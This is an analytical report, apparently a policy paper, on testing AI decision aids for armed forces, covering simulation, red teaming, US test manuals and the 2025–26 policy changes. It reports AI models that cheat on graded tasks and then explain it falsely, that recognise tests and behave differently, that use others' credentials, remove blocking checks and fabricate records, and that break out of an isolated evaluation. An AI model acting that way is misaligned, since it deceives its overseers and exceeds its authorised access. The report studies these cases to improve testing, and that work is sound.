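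Live trials are slow, so testers have to choose them well. On Fremont and colleagues' track, about eight people spent half a day setting up one scenario and another half day on about 25 runs. A few trials without a failure also do not prove that an alarm was false. If the aid fails in 14% of such raids, ten live trials have a 22% chance of showing no failure. Similarly, in the robot study, high-volume simulation exposed a rare error that further tests on the real robot could not completely rule out, so the cautious course was to plan with the simulated frequency.

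Reviewers may also dismiss real failures. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to take illegitimate shortcuts. The automatic graders marked some attempts as cheating, but the model's explanations sounded so honest that peralice suspected the graders were wrong. After looking more closely at the code, peralice found that the graders were right and the explanations were false.

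### Scenarios, measures and software versions

Scenarios written before deployment may miss what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company gave to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that no existing test had captured, and OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. OpenAI reports that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in use, and recommends that tests match real use in the mix and length of tasks.

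An armed force could also build simulated tests from incidents in exercises and operations, although this takes work. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports that 37% of participants rated the effort of turning a real problem into a starting point for simulation as high. Tests built from incidents also prepare the decision-support system for attacks that have already happened, but a competent enemy will look for new ones.

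*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends red teaming to find failures and field testing to measure how often they occur in ordinary use. The air-defence aid could run in the background for months while operators work without it. This would give a good estimate of how often it mistakes an airliner for a threat, but almost no information about how it performs during raids, since none occur in peacetime.

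A measure that suits engineers may not suit commanders. If the battery has two interceptors left and the invented aid ranks the most dangerous missile third, the aid passes its test but the missile gets through. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of military testing by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. It advises programme offices to keep revising their measures with testers and operators. That seems right as long as the revisions come between tests, for the same reason that testers set the failure threshold in advance. It also helps to report several measures together, such as missiles that got through, interceptors wasted and friendly aircraft endangered.

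Testers may examine only part of the product that is fielded. OpenAI ran many of the safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the extra safeguards that surround the model in use. The results therefore overstate the risk of misuse, which is the safer error. Testing a decision aid without its real display or network would more likely make the results too optimistic, because the test would leave out delays and clutter.

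The other difference comes from updates. A team can rerun three million simulated raids in under an hour on a thousand processors. A 30-day target for model updates, like the one the US military has set, therefore leaves ample time for simulation but much less for live trials and experiments with operators. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how combining earlier evidence with new tests can reduce the testing required, and how some confidence can carry over to a new version. Carrying confidence over is reasonable when an update changes one line of a ranking rule. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere in the scenario space, so the old version's clean record is weak evidence about the new one.

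### Models that recognise a test

A fixed ranking rule gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so it cannot behave differently in a test. But a language model inside the aid may respond to signs that a situation is artificial, such as invented country names or radar tracks that are too clean. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Current models can often recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute questioned two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus after they had finished a task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) reports that the share of tests the model identified rose from 12.5% in version 4.5 to 45.5% in version 4.6. The share in which it mentioned the test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the model was recognising tests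 less often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months.

It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. When peralice added one line telling the model that a task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison is clean because the rest of the task stayed the same, but it covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

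Models can do worse in a test than in real use even when they recognise the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

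This is probably because the models misidentified what the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the aim as respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% when they identified it as resisting malicious injected instructions, presumably because they treated the warning itself as an attack. These figures don't prove that misidentifying the aim caused the difference, since the cases that models identify correctly may be clearer and easier. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

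Other evidence suggests that evaluation awareness has small effects on behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on openly available models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers little, if at all. Anthropic saw worrying signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 but judged its effect on behaviour to be modest. In October 2025, however, the company had withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full scores on a set of extreme scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

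Military testers could handle a known bias more easily than one whose direction is uncertain. If models were always more cautious in tests, testers could add a safety margin. But a planning model that recommends restraint in a simulated crisis might be more or less aggressive in a real one. The crisis games described earlier used invented nations and plainly fictional events, so a current model would easily recognise them as tests.

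More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to build. OpenAI found that models can recognize even simulations based on real conversations when a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. Military staffs also customarily mark exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and removing the marking to make a test more realistic for the model would endanger everybody else on the network.

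Testers can also run each scenario with and without a statement that it is a test, as peralice did. A large change in the model's behaviour shows that it depends on the statement. If the behaviour stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected the test even without the statement.

A model's internal activity may not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt does not prove that the model recognised any particular prompt as a test. To check this directly, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever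 it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity using three families of methods, none of which did consistently better than chance.

At least for now, inspecting a model cannot establish that it will behave in use as it does in tests. The best available check is to compare its recommendations in tests with those logged in use, which a force can do for routine planning but hardly for a major war. For the tasks where this matters most, a designer can avoid the problem by using a component with fixed rules instead.

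### The charge of "security theater"

"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues applied the phrase to AI red teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), after studying the research literature and six exercises, mostly run by companies. The exercises had different and often vague aims. Some testers with little time kept attacking the same weak point because it gave easy results, and ignored harder ones. Organisations published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases.

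Feffer and colleagues object to claims that red teaming, as public documents define it, can address every possible risk. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and they offer a list of questions to improve it.

Part of this criticism does not apply to computational red teaming. A proper report of a search gives the scenario space, the simulator, the measure, the threshold and the number of runs, so another team can repeat it. But a large number of runs can also make a test look more thorough than it was. "The aid survived 10,000 simulated raids" sounds impressive even if the raids were variations of one template and the enemy always attacked the same way. Search programs, like hurried testers, also tend to return to a weakness that has already produced failures.

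Red teaming finds faults that other tests miss. Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between their three numbers and the dangerous cases, and they doubt that a few hand-picked tests could have revealed the pattern. OpenAI now gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for misconduct by its models. According to Infobae, these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* says the audits look for weaknesses that fixed tests and normal use don't reveal, but cannot show how often those weaknesses occur in practice.

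The claim that *nothing else* would have found these faults is harder to support. OpenAI is describing its own method, and none of these studies gave skilled human testers the same budget. In the study of industrial robots, half of the participants found the generated scenarios more challenging than their usual manual tests. Participants also said that the failures matched those they had seen on real robots, which is stronger evidence that the scenarios are realistic than that they are new. One participant would still repeat the tests in the real world.

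On balance, the criticism is right about using simulated tests to claim reliability but mostly wrong about using them to find faults. A programme office that cites a red-team exercise as proof that its aid is safe offers only the appearance of proof, however many scenarios it ran. But if the exercise exposes a weakness and engineers fix it, the aid improves, even though nobody can say how many weaknesses remain.

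Several questions from Feffer and colleagues help distinguish the two: what level of risk is acceptable, who will see the report, who has to fix the problems, and how anyone will check that the fix worked. If no result would have delayed the aid's fielding, the test had no bearing on the decision.

Outsiders can seldom ask these questions about military systems because armed forces have good reason to keep known failures secret. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a thorough test from an empty one. A force could help with this by giving the full results to cleared reviewers who do not answer to the programme office. It could also publish the number of runs, the threshold and the number of faults corrected without describing the faults.

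## How armed forces have proposed and begun to use these methods

The US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, has published rules on the evidence it expects before troops receive an AI system. The rules call for simulation, adversarial testing and test data that the developers have never seen, but they only partly cover decision-support systems. Since January 2026, the Department's leadership has listed testing among the obstacles to fielding AI quickly.

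### The manuals of December 2024

US military equipment goes through two kinds of test. Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still working on a system and can correct them. Operational testing checks whether troops can carry out their missions with the system in realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational tests of major programmes. In explaining its current policy, DOT&E writes that the complexity of software and AI "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone".

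The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must link the live system to simulations to "explore failure states" and see how the system performs when parts of it are degraded. The test strategy must also include simulations of rare and dangerous conditions, which would include a massed raid for the air-defence aid. Survivability tests must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model or extract information from it.

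The manual gives three techniques as examples of good practice. Combinatorial testing systematically covers the interactions between inputs, as the 1,331 runs did for three-way combinations in the air-defence example. Fuzz testing feeds the system random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing compares the outputs of similar systems and treats a disagreement as a sign of a fault. As the manual defines them, none of these techniques uses earlier results to choose the next run. A programme could therefore use all three without running the search that computational red teaming relies on.

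The rules on data are stricter. Developers and testers share one test set, but testers must also keep an independent set that developers never see. It can't contain any example from the other sets, and it has to include unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. This prevents developers from adjusting an aid until it passes a fixed list of raids, but the protection weakens with use because developers learn something about the hidden raids each time testers explain a failure. Under the manual, the independent set is expected to grow over time, which helps. But the set is based on existing scenarios, such as those the Department uses for defence planning, so testers still have to start from those scenarios and search more widely to find where the aid fails.

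The manual lets test agencies define how much testing is enough. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data contain the same combinations of features as the operational environment. These are better measures than the number of runs, but two programmes could set very different standards and both comply with the manual.

The manual's largest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers a classifier that labels a radar track as a decoy but not a language model that drafts courses of action.

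### When a simulator's results count as evidence

A second manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), covers the simulators. It applies when a programme wants to use simulated results "for record", or in the official evaluation, in place of live data it would otherwise need. The test agency must accredit the simulator, meaning accept it for a stated use, before those runs. For programmes that DOT&E oversees, only DOT&E can waive the requirement to accredit the simulator first.

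Accreditation starts with a plan that sets how much uncertainty in the results is acceptable. The simulator's managers then list the outputs they will compare with live data and the conditions they will vary. They also have to list any conditions they won't vary that could significantly affect the results. In the air-defence example, that rule would require them to disclose that every simulated missile flies straight. They can't validate the simulator with the same data they used to build or tune it.

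The manual separates two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects and shrinks with more runs. If the aid fails in 14% of 1,000 raids, the margin is about two percentage points, and 100,000 raids reduce it to about 0.2 points. Systematic uncertainty comes from an unknown but constant error, such as a wrong model of radar clutter, and stays the same however many raids the testers run. Validation reports have to estimate both, because a failure rate with a statistical margin of 0.2 points could still be wrong by ten points.

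Live data will never cover every condition. Where they are missing, the manual allows alternatives such as sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed model and expert review, but the gap may still prevent accreditation for those conditions. This makes combat simulations hard to accredit, since nobody has live data on how an enemy would conduct a major raid. The gap matters less for a search that engineers use only to decide where to look for faults. Such a search doesn't replace required live data, so the manual's wording suggests that it needs no accreditation.

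The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, listed both manuals without changes in July 2026. The Department has also added to its test rules since the 2025 staff cuts at DOT&E. Its *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect in February 2026.

### Search methods in a guidebook that leaves out decision aids

The methods closest to computational red teaming appear in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September 2025. Unlike the manuals, it offers advice and assigns no duties. It recommends four methods that bear directly on the search for failures:

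| Method | What testers do | Limit the guidebook gives |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomisation | Let a program vary the surroundings and the system's own sensors | Somebody has to choose realistic ranges |
| Boundary search | Look for conditions in which the results change rapidly | The simulation must be representative enough |
| Adversarial testing | Use a simulated, AI-driven enemy to probe for weaknesses | The assumed enemy may not behave like a real one |
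| Failure path testing | Trace sequences of events that could lead to an error | It can raise false alarms and miss real faults |

The guidebook also recommends continuing to test after a system enters service, partly with red teams, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare.

However, its scope excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". Its advice would apply to the invented air-defence aid if the aid could fire an interceptor without an operator, but the aid is excluded because it only ranks threats for a person. This exclusion is understandable in a guidebook about machines that act alone, but it is a poor guide to risk. Both versions of the aid could fail in the same raids, and an operator who accepts every recommendation within seconds adds little protection. A programme office can still use the guidebook's methods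 to test decision aids. A separate guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI-enabled systems more generally.

### The cuts at the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at DOT&E. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), describes some of the office's work as redundant and an obstacle to deploying systems rapidly. The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, down from a staff of 94, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that the cuts are expected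 to save $300 million a year. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the Department also ended the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, did for the office.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its starting figure differs slightly from the one in press reports because the GAO counted authorised civilian posts.

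| Civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office has regained some posts, including nearly all of those in cyber assessment, which is probably its closest work to adversarial testing. The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. But if that number is still 173, there are now nearly four programmes per civilian post, up from about three.

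Staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of one support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The staffing figures support the staff's views, although the recent loss of most of the office's civilian posts may have influenced them.

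Although GAO does not single out AI, the cuts affect the testing of AI aids because DOT&E has to approve each listed programme's simulation strategy, review the simulator's validation and analyse the results independently. DOT&E now has less capacity to check compliance with the written requirements, which have not changed. An official without radar experience, for example, could confirm that a validation report exists but would be less likely to notice an error in the simulator's model of radar clutter.

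Some staff also worried that the armed services might avoid certain tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. A programme could then escape scrutiny even if the manuals stayed the same.

### The assessment team and sandboxes ordered by Congress

Section 1533 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, creates a team to assess AI models across the Department of Defense. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, says that the chief digital and AI officer leads the team, that it must assess major AI systems by 2028, and that it ends by 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* adds that the team must develop a Department-wide assessment framework. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*,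 a less authoritative source, gives deadlines of June 2026 for setting up the team and June 2027 for the framework. It also lists performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements among the framework's required contents.

A common framework could fill the gap that the AI manual leaves for generative models. But having the chief digital and AI officer lead the team creates a conflict of interest. His office runs Maven, and under the Department's AI strategy it is also responsible for measuring how fast AI reaches the troops. If the team found that a Maven component failed too often, the officer would be judging his own product and slowing his own schedule. DOT&E's independence from the programmes it reviews is meant to avoid this problem, so the loss of its staff matters more.

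Section 1534 concerns sandboxes, isolated computing environments where people can try out AI without affecting working systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) lists an April 2026 deadline for a task force to establish them. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes their purpose as speeding up experimentation, training and development. Testers could also use sandboxes to search for failures, but they would need a validated simulator and a record of every run, which an ordinary sandbox may lack.

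The act also restricts which models testers can use. Section 1532 bars the Department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The secretary may grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation. A red team would therefore need a waiver to have a Chinese model play a Chinese commander, or to study how such a model makes mistakes.

The House Armed Services Committee has proposed, for the 2027 act, a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Testers could use the incident reports to rebuild each incident in a simulator and vary the conditions.

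### The January 2026 strategy and Ender's Foundry

Three weeks after the 2026 act became law, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritised speed. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) orders the chief digital and AI officer to make it possible to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. In it, he accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend.

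The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas from which the Department must remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum doesn't name the test manuals, but they are departmental rules, so the board could presumably waive parts of them. The board could not waive the assessments that Congress ordered in Section 1533.

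The strategy's metrics may matter as much as what it permits. It calls for data on how fast AI reaches users, how much they use it and how it affects missions, and it ties future funding mainly to usage and mission impact. Usage is a risky measure for a decision aid because an artillery targeter who accepts recommendations all day counts as a heavy user whether or not the targets are correct. Mission impact is a better measure, but only if somebody also counts the wrong recommendations. The public memorandum orders benchmarks for only one quality of models, objectivity, by which it means truthful answers without ideological "tuning".

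Seven projects are supposed to set the pace, and one of them, Ender's Foundry, concerns simulation. The memorandum describes it in one sentence, which promises faster development of AI-enabled simulation, with "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", to stay ahead of enemies who use AI. The terms presumably mean that simulation results will guide developers and operational units, whose experience will in turn improve the simulation. A separate project, Swarm Forge, brings elite units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.

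A simulator built for training or tactics could also test decision aids, but testing them is a different task. A search for tactics changes the defenders' plan and keeps the version that wins most often, while a search for failures has to keep the aid unchanged. Work on human-machine teaming measures how well operators and the aid perform together. Researchers could get excellent results in both tactics and teaming without ever running the combination of decoys, delay and timing that makes the invented aid fail.

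The feedback loops could weaken a later test. If developers improve an aid every week in the same simulator that testers will use to judge it, the aid may learn to exploit the simulator's quirks, such as missiles that always fly straight. The ban on validating a simulator with the data used to tune it addresses a similar problem. Ender's Foundry would support testing better if it withheld some scenarios, and preferably a second simulator, from the developers.

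The memorandum set a six-month deadline, 9 July 2026, for the intended users of each project to demonstrate it for the first time. Agent Network, the project for AI agents in battle management, launched in June. A demonstration would show that users can operate the software, but not that testers have validated the simulator or used it to look for failures.

### How much time testing is worth

There are good reasons to field an improved decision aid quickly. The version already in service also makes mistakes, and a delay leaves its users with them for longer. An enemy may be updating its own systems in the meantime. Some faults also appear only in use, so they are found sooner if the new version is fielded sooner.

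Suppose the current air-defence aid misses the dangerous missile in 6% of raids. A new version has a 90% chance of being sound and missing it in 3% of raids, and a 10% chance of having a hidden fault and missing it in 30%. The new version would be in service for at most 26 weeks before the next model arrives. One week of simulation would reveal the fault two times out of three, and 13 weeks of simulation and live trials would always reveal it. If testers find the fault, the force keeps the old version. The table gives the expected share of raids in which the aid misses the missile over the 26 weeks, including the time spent waiting for tests to finish.

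| Choice | Fault occurs by chance | Enemy finds the fault and always exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Field the new version at once | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| Test for 1 week | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Test for 13 weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

When the fault occurs by chance, immediate fielding is slightly better than keeping the old version, as the strategy's supporters would expect. One week of testing is much better than either, and it beats 13 weeks because the better version enters service sooner. If the enemy can exploit the fault, 13 weeks of testing is best, and both immediate fielding and one week of testing are worse than keeping the old version.

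The figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how likely a hidden fault is, how quickly tests can find it, and whether an enemy can find it too. The strategy does not estimate any of these. Its judgement that delay is the greater risk may be right for software that drafts supply reports, where mistakes are usually easy to correct, but it is much harder to defend for software that ranks missiles or proposes targets, because an enemy has a strong reason to look for the fault.

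Fast fielding also makes it more important to be able to undo mistakes. The Department of Defense's AI manual requires test organisations to support monitoring of fielded systems, including the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. This works for faults that emerge gradually in routine use, but it would not help if a first raid exposed a fault within minutes.

### Shared simulators and common evidence

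Much of the delay comes from preparing the test, which the Department could do before a new model arrives. Programme offices must submit their plan for validating a simulator to DOT&E at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the runs for record. A team that started on the day of a model's release would therefore use up the 30-day target before its first official run. If it already had an accredited simulator, it could begin at once, provided the new model had the same intended use.

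CNAS proposes that the Department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly with shared models of terrain, friendly forces and threats, so that each programme does not build its own. DOT&E has similar plans for lasting test facilities "accredited for use by all stakeholders". Both are proposals, and validation is the hard part. Under the simulation manual, accreditation applies to one intended use, so a shared radar model accepted for testing a missile's guidance would need another review before anyone used it to test a threat-ranking aid. Sharing would still save work, because the second reviewer could reuse the live data and concentrate on what differs.

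Shared tools would also make results comparable. If two companies test their aids in different simulators, the difference between failure rates of 2% and 5% may reflect the simulators more than the aids. However, an error in a shared simulator would affect every programme at once, and there would be no independent results to check against. Keeping one different simulator for spot checks would reduce that risk at a modest cost.

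CNAS also proposes that contracts require developers to say which parts of a system use AI, since testers may otherwise overlook "hidden AI". It recommends that the Department turn principles such as equitability into quantities testers can measure, and that testers share case studies. The manuals already require some of this evidence, including "model cards" that describe a model's capabilities and limits, and reports on how uncertain a simulator's results are. No common format yet links these documents to a full record of the search, including what the developers had seen beforehand.

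Some of this evidence will stay secret, because the Department of Defense requires programmes to protect any validation report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit. A shared standard would still help, because cleared reviewers could use it to compare programmes.

### Programmes in other countries

Work outside the United States ranges from claims in the press to trials in military exercises. The table compares it with the main American projects.

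| Work | Stage | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| NATO data farming | Demonstrated at a 2024 exercise | Military staff used a simple simulation to plan border patrols |
| Singapore's Automated Red Teaming | Demonstrated in published experiments | A search found attacks that defeat simulated defences |
| Chinese generator of carrier-aviation emergencies | Demonstrated in published research | Language models propose causes, and experts judged the results |
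| Xi'an scenario generator | Announced | Press reports give a speed, which Reuters could not verify |
| SABER | Funded, with contracts awarded | Red teams attack AI on real vehicles |
| Ender's Foundry | Announced, with a deadline for a demonstration | Faster AI-enabled simulation |

The NATO and Singaporean projects went furthest in showing that the tools work, but they used the tools to improve or attack plans rather than to test decision-support systems. The Chinese generator produces difficult situations but does not test a fielded decision aid in them. SABER comes closest to testing military AI as an enemy would. None of these projects has published a search for failures in a decision-support system that troops use. Armed forces may well do such work in secret, so the public record shows what the methods can do better than it shows how widely forces use them.

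### Keeping the test environment isolated

Linking a live decision aid to a simulation could put simulated missiles on the screens of a real air-defence battery, or let an AI agent under test send messages or commands to real networks. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cyber evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated.

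The safest place to test a military planning agent is a copy of the network that receives recorded data and has no route back to the original. Before running the agent, testers should also try to break out of the copy themselves, because a misconfigured barrier looks the same as a sound one until something crosses it. However, isolation makes the test less realistic and easier for an agent to recognise, because copied data go out of date and outside services do not respond.
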